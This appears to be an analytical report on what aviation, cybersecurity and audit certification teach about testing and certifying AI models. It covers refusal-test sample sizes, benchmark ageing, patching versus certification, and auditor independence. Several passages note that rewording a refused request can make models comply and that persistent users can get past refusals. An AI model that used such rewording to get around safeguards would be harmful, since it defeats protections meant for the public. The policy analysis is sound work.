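The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. To show a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

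Regulators therefore rely partly on evidence of how carefully the developer worked. According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. This impressive record is partly due to pilots and backup systems, and it excludes crashes in which software correctly carried out an unsafe requirement, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

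Version B of the standard dates from 1992 and version C from 2011, a gap of 19 years. A standard can last that long when it mostly describes work that any careful software team has to do. Version C also put newer programming techniques into separate supplements, so the main text changed less. A list of test requests for an AI model would be useless long before 19 years had passed.

### The same arithmetic for AI models

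AI evaluators can run trials much faster than aircraft can fly. If a model refuses all 200 requests in the refusal test, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model complies with fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such requests. Showing a compliance rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests with no failures. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million, which is expensive but possible.

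Scoring would then be the weak point. A scoring model that misjudged one reply in 1,000 would make about 3,000 errors in 3 million replies, far more than the handful of failures the evaluator was looking for. The result would also apply only to requests like those in the sample. Levy and Perl cite research in which slightly changing the form of a request, but not its meaning, switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

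Levy and Perl propose a goal-based scheme that needs fewer trials. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, and a statistical tool estimates whether a neural network meets the limit. The tool slightly alters an input many times and records the network's highest confidence score for a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to those scores, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

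The curve substitutes for data on rare failures that nobody has observed, so the estimate is only as good as the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores do not always fit a curve. Their method also covers only random variation, not deliberate attacks. Someone who wants a nerve agent recipe will keep rewording the request until something works, and a random sample of requests does not represent those attempts well.

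### A standard for machine learning in aircraft

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why DO-178C does not suit neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual numerical weight to a written requirement. Measuring which parts of the software the tests exercised does not help either, because almost every input activates all the network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

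SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to fill the gap. Its draft standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | SAE's G-34 and EUROCAE's WG-114 begin joint work |
| April 2021 | The committee publishes its review of the gaps in existing standards |
| December 2024 | It publishes a shared vocabulary |
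| April 2025 | SAE's first ballot on the draft ends, with about 1,800 comments |
| August 2025 | EUROCAE opens a 45-day consultation, and the committee aims to publish in June 2026 |
| 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE's target date for publishing the standard, which it lists as a draft |

The review was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The ballot and consultation dates come from the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The current target comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

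After seven years, the draft covers only part of the field. It applies to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only for functions at level C or below, which excludes those whose failure would be serious enough to require level A or B. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE does not expect its report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until mid-2027. Developers use reinforcement learning to train today's chatbots, so the first edition would not cover those systems.

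The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing its own guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document the training data, test the model on separate data, estimate how well its performance will carry over to new inputs, and show that the model performs no worse after it is moved onto aircraft hardware. Like DO-178C, the guidance describes what developers should do but leaves performance targets to be set for each application.

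EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations) reported that a second proposal, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. The comment period on the first closed in March, but in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that may operate with no human present.

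The FAA has started with individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, who can ignore it. The company chose this function because a failure would do little harm. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data, its operating conditions and its test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance. This account comes from Cofer, who works for Collins. Working through a real case lets a regulator learn what evidence is obtainable before it writes a general rule, though an altitude adviser offers little guidance on how to approve a flight-control system.

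### Microsoft's comparison of eight fields

Microsoft's 2025 comparison groups aviation with medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals as fields with strict testing before release. These systems give strong assurance of safety, but they are expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where results depend heavily on a changing environment, use more adaptive systems. In those fields, regulators may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement.

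According to the comparison, genome editing and nanoscience are closer to general-purpose AI because their risks vary so much with how they are used. Experts in both fields found it hard to set risk thresholds in the abstract and favoured rules for particular applications.

Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it would benefit if governments chose flexible rules over approval before release. It brought in outside experts to write the case studies, but it chose the fields and drew the lessons. It also slightly overstates the contrast between tests that can adapt and tests that have legal consequences. American regulators change the scenarios in their bank stress tests every year, yet the results help determine how much capital large banks must hold.

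Under Part 23, the FAA still has to approve a design before manufacturers can build it for use, but the manufacturer can propose how to show that the design meets the rules. Governments could therefore require approval for the most capable AI models without writing the tests into law.

### What carries over to AI models

An aircraft designer can list what each system is for and work out what happens if it fails. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests asking applicants what task their AI system supports, what its operating limits are and what people should not use it for. Collins could answer those questions for its altitude adviser, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot answer them fully, because its customers decide what the model is for and some will ignore the limits.

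A goal such as "the model must be safe" would therefore give a regulator very little to judge. A workable goal would name a hazard and a kind of user, such as a person without laboratory training who wants to make a nerve agent. The regulator could then accept one or more tests for that hazard and replace them as models change. But the regulator would need a separate goal for each hazard, and would miss any hazard nobody had thought of.

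A goal also needs at least one accepted method from the day it takes effect. The FAA postponed its rule by eight months to prepare, but still had no accepted ASTM standard when the rule took effect. Applicants could use the old rules, however, and some FAA staff kept checking new methods against them for important gaps. AI regulators have no old rules for dangerous capabilities, so their first accepted tests would have to serve that purpose too.

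Regulators would also need enough experts to judge alternative tests. The FAA struggled to review standards and applicants' own methods even though it had certified small aircraft for decades. A new AI regulator would deal with fewer companies, but each might propose a different test, and the regulator could easily come to depend on the developer to explain why its test was adequate.

Evidence about development work would be weaker for AI than for ordinary software. An auditor can check how a developer selected its training data, which versions it tested and whether it investigated failures, but cannot trace a dangerous answer to a faulty line of code. Aviation regulators have responded to this weakness by keeping machine learning out of the most critical functions for now. A government could similarly bar a general-purpose model from controlling a power station, but that would not stop someone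 from asking the same model for help with an attack. The equivalent restriction for that risk would be on releasing the model at all.

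## Can certification keep up with a changing product? Evidence from cybersecurity

An aircraft maker can build the same approved design for decades, but phone and browser makers release security patches about once a month, and each patch creates a version that no evaluator has examined. AI developers also change their models often, and attackers find new ways around the safeguards of even unchanged models. Governments have certified the security of computer products since the 1980s, and their experience shows how well certification works when products change and new attacks appear.

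### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

By 1970 the US military was planning to share large computers among many users, and had to stop people without clearance from reading secret files. It first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to write criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. It published the criteria in 1983 in a document known as the Orange Book, which sorted products into classes from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for a formally verified design.

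Few products went through the process. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, about five a year, with only 15 in the top three classes. Officials had expected products to start in the lower classes and climb, but few customers wanted the stricter controls. Evaluators also kept reinterpreting the criteria and asking for more documents. According to Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), an evaluation could take two or three years, so approved products were always out of date.

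Meanwhile, European countries had written their own criteria, so an American company selling in both markets faced two evaluations. In the 1990s the United States and its allies merged their schemes into the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

The new scheme probably did not make products much safer. Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". In 2014 the American scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems and kept only narrow tests of particular features, because the security benefit of the broad evaluations did not justify their cost. Lipner used to run Microsoft's secure development programme, so he knew these evaluations from the vendor's side. But Anderson, an academic, is just as critical. He calls this kind of testing "moribund" and sees only limited success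 in specialised markets such as smartcards.

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the cybersecurity case study for Microsoft's comparison of eight fields. He accepts that setting standards and testing against them is still the closest thing to an answer anyone has found, but calls it "at best a partial success". He attributes the failures partly to politics and policy, and thinks AI standards may fail in similar ways.

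The Orange Book did have some good effects. Most major vendors added basic access controls to their operating systems to pass an evaluation, and those controls are common today. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway.

### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) outlines the main steps and roles in an evaluation. With the choice of level and the final certificate added, the process works roughly like this:

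1. The maker writes a security target. This document defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, which threats the product should resist and what the maker assumes about its surroundings.
2. The maker usually bases the target on a protection profile, a template of requirements for one class of product, such as smartcards or firewalls.
3. It chooses an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 (functional testing) to EAL7 (thorough testing and a formally verified design).
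4. A licensed laboratory checks the maker's evidence against the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities.
5. A national authority issues the certificate, and the other member countries recognise it.

The assurance level describes how closely the laboratory examined the product, and the security target limits what it examined. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could never connect a device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested that route. A chatbot's security target could similarly include the assumption that users never reword a refused request. The chatbot could then be certified at a high assurance level even if any persistent user could get past its refusals.

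### The choice between certified and repaired

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, which causes trouble as soon as someone finds a serious flaw:

1. A laboratory evaluates version 1.0, and the authority certifies it.
2. A researcher discovers a flaw in version 1.0.
3. The maker repairs the flaw in version 1.1.
4. The certificate still covers only version 1.0 until the authority accepts the change.
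5. In the meantime, an owner who must use certified products can either keep the flawed version or install the repaired one without a valid certificate.

If the maker releases a patch every month and the authority takes a year to certify a version, that version is about 12 patches behind by the time it is certified. Anderson concludes that the Common Criteria cannot cope with commercial products that get monthly patches.

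The scheme does let makers make small changes through a "maintenance update" without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates to products in which someone had found a flaw since certification. One update fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. Another apparently left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that the feature would stay switched off. In several updates, flaws were dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, for reasons given in a report that is not public.

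### The FIPS 140 queue

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has the same problem. A cryptographic module is the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and a Canadian agency review the results before validating it. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page last reviewed in November 2026, reports more than 1,000 active modules and over 5,000 validated since the programme began.

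Federal agencies have little freedom to use unvalidated modules. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. This applies even if the module has been repaired, so an agency that installs the repaired version before it is validated is, for compliance purposes, no longer encrypting its data.

After NIST introduced a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2020, the wait for a review grew long. The figure for 2020 comes from *Recent and Upcoming Changes in the CMVP* (2020), a newsletter from the testing laboratory atsec, and the later figures come from *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, an article by the consultancy Corsec.

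| Date | Wait under FIPS 140-2 | Wait under FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | About 9 months | Submissions just opening |
| October 2023 | 396 days | 647 days |
| May 2024 | 393 days | 728 days |

In May 2024, the wait for validation was about two years, long enough for a company that released monthly patches to issue about 24 of them. By then, only 19 modules had completed validation under FIPS 140-3.

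NIST responded with an interim certificate, valid for two years instead of five, for modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains that the certificate also gave less assurance, because NIST reviewed the modules less rigorously. Companies could instead keep waiting for a full certificate.

NIST also automated part of the paperwork. atsec's *First SP800-140Br1 compliant FIPS 140-3 certificates* describes a format in which laboratories enter facts about a module in structured tables. Software then checks the entries against rules and merges them into the public security document. NIST expected this format to make reviews much faster.

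By late 2024 atsec considered the queue "much improved", but some waits were still long. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel module spent 341 days on NIST's list from June 2025, 250 of them waiting for a review to start. The queue for a first review now looks short. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 13 of 181 modules waiting for a review. Nine of these had joined that stage in the previous five weeks. The other four had been there since 2025, but they may have been waiting for a laboratory to pay the fee required before a review can start. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from automation and how much from the lighter interim reviews.

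Slow validation delays new protections as well as repairs. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Hurst (2026) notes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the matching FIPS certificate followed about 19 months later. Even then, a customer whose supplier had built the old library into its product had to wait for the supplier's new build. Hurst found that only 23 of 854 validation records covered the main new algorithms.

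On 21 September 2026 NIST moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The modules still work, but under NIST's definition agencies "should not include" them in new purchases (Allison, *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*). NIST had set the date six years in advance, but for part of that time companies seeking a replacement certificate faced a queue of up to two years.

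### Known flaws in certified products

These delays would be easier to justify if certified products were much safer than others. Janovsky and colleagues studied how often certified products have known flaws by writing software that matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database.

| | Active certificates | Archived certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,631 | 3,725 |
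| With at least one known flaw | 88 (5.4%) | 274 (7.4%) |

These percentages are probably too low. The database leaves out many flaws, especially in smartcards, and the team set the software to avoid false matches, even if it missed some real ones. When the team checked 100 certificates by hand, 89 per cent of the product matches were correct. The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, so the figures cannot show whether certification reduces flaws.

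About 59 per cent of the flaws became public after the product was certified, as one would expect when products stay in use for years. The other 41 per cent were already public, but the laboratories did not necessarily miss them. The maker may have already patched the product or left the affected part out of the evaluation.

Products that were evaluated more rigorously tended to have less severe flaws, but not noticeably fewer of them. Assurance level had a correlation of −0.28 with the average severity of flaws and −0.02 with their number, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Specific requirements, such as independent testing and vulnerability assessment, were similarly correlated with lower severity. Stricter evaluation may have prevented some of the worst flaws, but companies that pay for it may also be more careful to begin with.

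Certificates rarely seem to end early because of a flaw. The team found 43 that were valid for less than a year, and only two of those products had a known flaw during that time. The schemes do not publish why certificates end, so a buyer cannot tell whether one ended because of a security problem or for a commercial reason.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

A flaw in one certified part can spread to many other certified products. The maker of an identity card, for example, builds on a certified chip and cites the chip's certificate in the card's own. In 2017, researchers made public ROCA, a flaw in how a software library on Infineon's chips generated encryption keys, which let attackers work out a private key from the matching public key. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked the flaw directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those.

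Estonia's identity cards, which Estonians could use to vote online, contained an affected chip. In June 2017 an Austrian company's incident report went to all EU members, but it named two other card products and a company that had not made the chip. The Estonian card's certificate had no direct link to those products, so an expert could have connected them only by working out that they shared the same software library. The Estonian government learned about the flaw only at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections.

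AI products have a similar dependence, because many companies build on the same few models. A new way around one model's safeguards could affect hundreds of products at once. If a public register listed which model version each certified product uses, an authority could quickly warn the owners of the affected products.

EUCLEAK, which became public in 2024, was another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic code. Someone with laboratory equipment and physical access to a device could use it to recover a private key. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists EUCLEAK and ROCA among the flaws that shipped in FIPS-validated modules. It also mentions that the self-tests required by FIPS caused a flaw in a YubiKey, a device for logging in securely. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations* gives an example from 2009, when researchers found the same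 fatal flaw in many encrypted USB drives that had all completed a FIPS 140 evaluation.

The Infineon chips did not change when researchers published these flaws. A rule that required new tests only when a product changed would therefore have missed both.

### The EU's newer rules

The EU has tried to make certification more compatible with patching. Its scheme, EUCC, has applied the Common Criteria since February 2025 under Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/482. A maker can ask the laboratory to evaluate its patching procedure along with the product, and can then release some patches without waiting for a new certificate.

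The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by making manufacturers responsible for a product's security after the sale. It covers a wide range of hardware and software, from smart door locks to browsers, and takes full effect in December 2027. The first supporting standard appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of general principles for managing security from design until the product is taken out of use.

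That standard took 21 months from the Commission's request, while EN 18286, the first AI Act standard, took 38 months from request to adoption. But general principles are probably the easiest part to agree on, and more than 30 standards are still in preparation. ETSI released drafts for 17 types of product in August 2026, including operating systems, routers and internet-connected toys. SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reported that final versions should follow by December. If they do, manufacturers will have about a year to apply them.

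A similar duty for AI would require developers to keep watching for new attacks and repair their models when they find one. That would work for models offered through an online service, because the developer can update the model for everyone at once, but much less well for models whose weights people have downloaded, because the developer cannot make those people install a repair.

### How fast AI benchmarks age

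For AI, the test can go out of date as well as the product. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a test of the same name, which covers reasoning across many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 66 points.

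In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models repair real software. About 18 months later, in February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

| What happened | Time in months |
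|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified went from release to worn out | 18 |
| OpenSSL's new algorithms waited for a FIPS certificate | 19 |
| The first Cyber Resilience Act standard went from request to publication | 21 |
| The top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2% | 22 |
| An ISO/IEC project must reach the approval stage | 36 |
| EN 18286 went from request to citation | 41 |
| An ISO standard must reach its first stability date | Up to 60 |
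| NIST replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3 | 72 |

A committee that started writing Humanity's Last Exam into a standard in January 2025 would have until January 2028 to reach the approval stage, but within two years models could answer most of the questions. Even the fastest procedure in the table, for the Cyber Resilience Act, would have produced a standard just as the test was becoming less able to distinguish between the best models.

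A faster committee would not solve everything, because the two benchmarks became less useful for different reasons. Humanity's Last Exam became easier as models improved, while SWE-bench Verified had leaked questions and faulty scoring. A committee can correct faulty scoring, but it needs new questions to replace leaked ones and harder questions to measure better models.

High scores are also less of a problem for some safety tests than for tests used to rank models. If a refusal test checks that a model refuses known kinds of request, a score near 100 per cent is the desired result, and the test remains useful until attackers find new kinds. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon also gives a clear answer when the model completes every task, but low scores on it become less useful as elicitation methods improve.

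### Ways to keep a test current

A committee could put a test's tasks in a separate annex and leave revisions to a maintenance agency. The Common Criteria is structured similarly. Its general criteria stay the same, while protection profiles cover particular products. Since 2015, companies in the same industry have developed shared profiles with input from governments and academics. Anderson argues that vendors have captured this process outside Europe. Buyers can now find certified fax machines that do not encrypt faxes. An annex on AI tests would need independent reviewers who could reject weak revisions, because developers could otherwise end up writing the part of the standard that decides whether they pass.

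Rolling test sets replace some or all of their questions on a schedule, as China's standard does every month, to deal with questions that have leaked or become outdated. But every new set brings new sampling error. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 96 per cent, the pass mark is 95, and an evaluator draws 200 new requests at random every three months. The model will fail any one test about 18 per cent of the time. It has a 45 per cent chance of passing four in a row (0.82 to the fourth power), so it would probably fail at least once in a year without having changed.

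Using 2,000 requests instead of 200 would cut the chance of failing one test to about 1 per cent. Reference models with known scores would also help. If they all score four points lower on a new set, its questions are probably harder, and the evaluator can adjust the pass mark instead of failing every developer.

Expiry dates are simpler and would force a committee or certifier to look again even if nobody had complained, but they would also give reviewers more work. With more than 1,000 FIPS modules, five-year certificates mean about 200 renewals a year. One-year certificates would raise that to more than 1,000, and NIST has already struggled with a smaller load. There are far fewer advanced AI models, so annual expiry would be easier to manage, especially if the dates were spread over the year. NIST's decision to retire every FIPS 140-2 certificate on the same day encouraged companies to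 seek replacements at the same time.

The tests could have expiry dates too. A regulator might stop accepting a test after 12 months unless a laboratory had shown that the questions had not leaked and the scoring was still correct. Both benchmarks took longer than 12 months to become useless, so this rule would have required a check of each one before then.

Re-testing a product after a change is the most direct way to avoid having to choose between a certified product and a repaired one, but it depends on who decides whether a change is large enough to matter. Under the Common Criteria, the maker's analysis of a change stays confidential. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing it, along with a list of every flaw the maker considered. They also want laboratories to automate some tests and publish them so that others can repeat them.

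Automation suits AI because software can run a refusal test whenever a developer changes a model, its safety filter or its tools. The developer could release an urgent fix at once if the automated score had not fallen, and a laboratory could review the change afterwards. A new model, or an existing one with a new ability such as running code, would still need a full evaluation before release.

New attacks should also trigger re-testing, even if the product has not changed. In 2000, for example, a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes without testing it against "bumping", which had become a serious threat by 2010. Anderson reports that insurers' laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American ones seem reluctant, perhaps because they fear being sued. An AI certifier could face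 the same pressure from a developer with billions of dollars of sales at stake. The certificate's terms could require suspension whenever a second laboratory reproduces a serious new attack, which would reduce the pressure because the certifier would not have to decide each case afresh.

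## Who should run and pay for the tests? Evidence from aircraft certification and audits

A certifier that suspends a large developer's certificate may lose its best client. The pressure to be lenient would be weaker if someone other than the developer chose and paid the certifier, or if a government ran the tests itself. But outsiders know the product less well, and they need access that only the developer can give. American aviation regulators have relied on manufacturers' own staff for decades to help certify aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can fail. A trial of pollution audits in India shows what can happen when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check.

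### Why the FAA delegates checks to manufacturers

The FAA must certify American aircraft before they are sold or used in the United States, but it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. These designees stay on the manufacturer's payroll. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives two main reasons for the arrangement: the FAA has a limited staff, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Delegation also moves some of the cost of certification from taxpayers to manufacturers.

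The process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets the rules.
2. The FAA decides which checks to keep and which to delegate.
3. Designees inspect and test the delegated parts and decide whether they comply.
4. The FAA reviews the designees' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the certificate.

The FAA was supposed to delegate the certification of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved with anything new or critical to safety. In practice, designees often carry out more than 90 per cent of certification activities. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

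### What the flight-control software did

The 737 MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Two sensors measured the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor was faulty, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

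This happened on two flights. On 29 October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, it activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but an extra pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

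### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have drawn closer scrutiny from the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced how other information did not reach the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA |
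| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | The committee had no evidence that the designee who agreed to this told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed | The officials who agreed, hours later, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
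| June 2016 | After a test flight, a designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted | The designee did not pass the concerns on |

FAA guidance assumes pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. At least four designees knew about the simulator result, but no rule required Boeing to share it. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the 2016 redesign, so its safety case described a weaker version of the software than the one it put into service.

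Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so that requirement alone would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In a company survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

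The government's inspector general similarly found that Boeing did not report "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS to the FAA, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). The FAA had at first kept the right to review MCAS itself, but Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the agency handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

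A later audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. They still ended up with what the office called a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. An audit that checked only whether they had followed the procedure would therefore have found little wrong.

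### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each designee, and a manufacturer's supervisors may not interfere with designees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding of compliance for critical features of large airliners.

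The evidence on whether delegation has improved is limited. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its designees, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. The Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its audit as open. One is to update the rule on how the FAA certifies changes to existing aircraft, which covered the 737 MAX.

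A closed recommendation shows that the FAA changed a procedure, but not whether designees report more problems as a result. When the audit came out, Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, quoted its warning that "much work remains". A more direct measure would be how often designees take a concern to the FAA against their employer's wishes, and what happens to them afterwards.

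### The defence of delegation

Delegation has a better record than the 737 MAX suggests. The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, regulators around the world also delegate, and the inspector general describes the agency's safety record as historically excellent. If designees carry out 90 per cent of certification activities, and those activities are of similar size, doing everything itself would give the FAA about ten times as much work. The agency would probably have to recruit many of the extra engineers from the manufacturers.

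Boeing's designees also spotted the fault. In December 2015, one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 colleagues heard about another concern after the test flight. Outside inspectors who knew the aircraft less well might not have thought to ask. The checking worked in these cases, but the answers stayed inside the company.

Government inspectors would not have been immune to pressure either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. The Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again. Those tests took place after both crashes,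 when public attention was at its height.

It is also uncertain how much the pressure on designees contributed to the crashes. According to Insurance Journal, the inspector general found evidence of undue pressure at Boeing while the FAA was certifying the aircraft, but none of those cases related directly to the 737 MAX.

An AI regulator could borrow the FAA's original rule and delegate only routine tests. Developers could run refusal tests on every new version, for example, while the regulator ran the tests for dangerous capabilities. But tests for dangerous capabilities need the most expertise and the best access, so the regulator's staffing problem would matter most there. A cheaper option would be a duty to disclose, which would require a developer's testers to send every serious result straight to the regulator, including results from early versions of a model.

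### The Gujarat trial

An outside auditor still has a conflict of interest if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in India, has required polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the plant's air and water, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred auditors from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for false reports.

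Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to the audits, and randomly assigned 233 to the new system for two years. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
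- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more.

Audit results under the old system were largely fictional. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit for particles in the air, while the engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

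| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from picking better auditors. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39 and 14 per cent shows.

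Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. If readings followed a normal distribution, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile of the old range to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten.

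The trial tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without a fixed fee, the auditor might not be able to afford the work.

### How far the trial carries over to AI

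Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But an AI auditor who wants next year's contract has the same conflict of interest, and the Gujarat auditors cheated despite rotation limits and the threat of losing their licences. Similar safeguards for AI auditors may therefore be too weak if developers still choose and pay them. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would assign auditors and collect fees centrally, which are two of the four parts of the Gujarat reform, but its listed tasks do not include re-checks.

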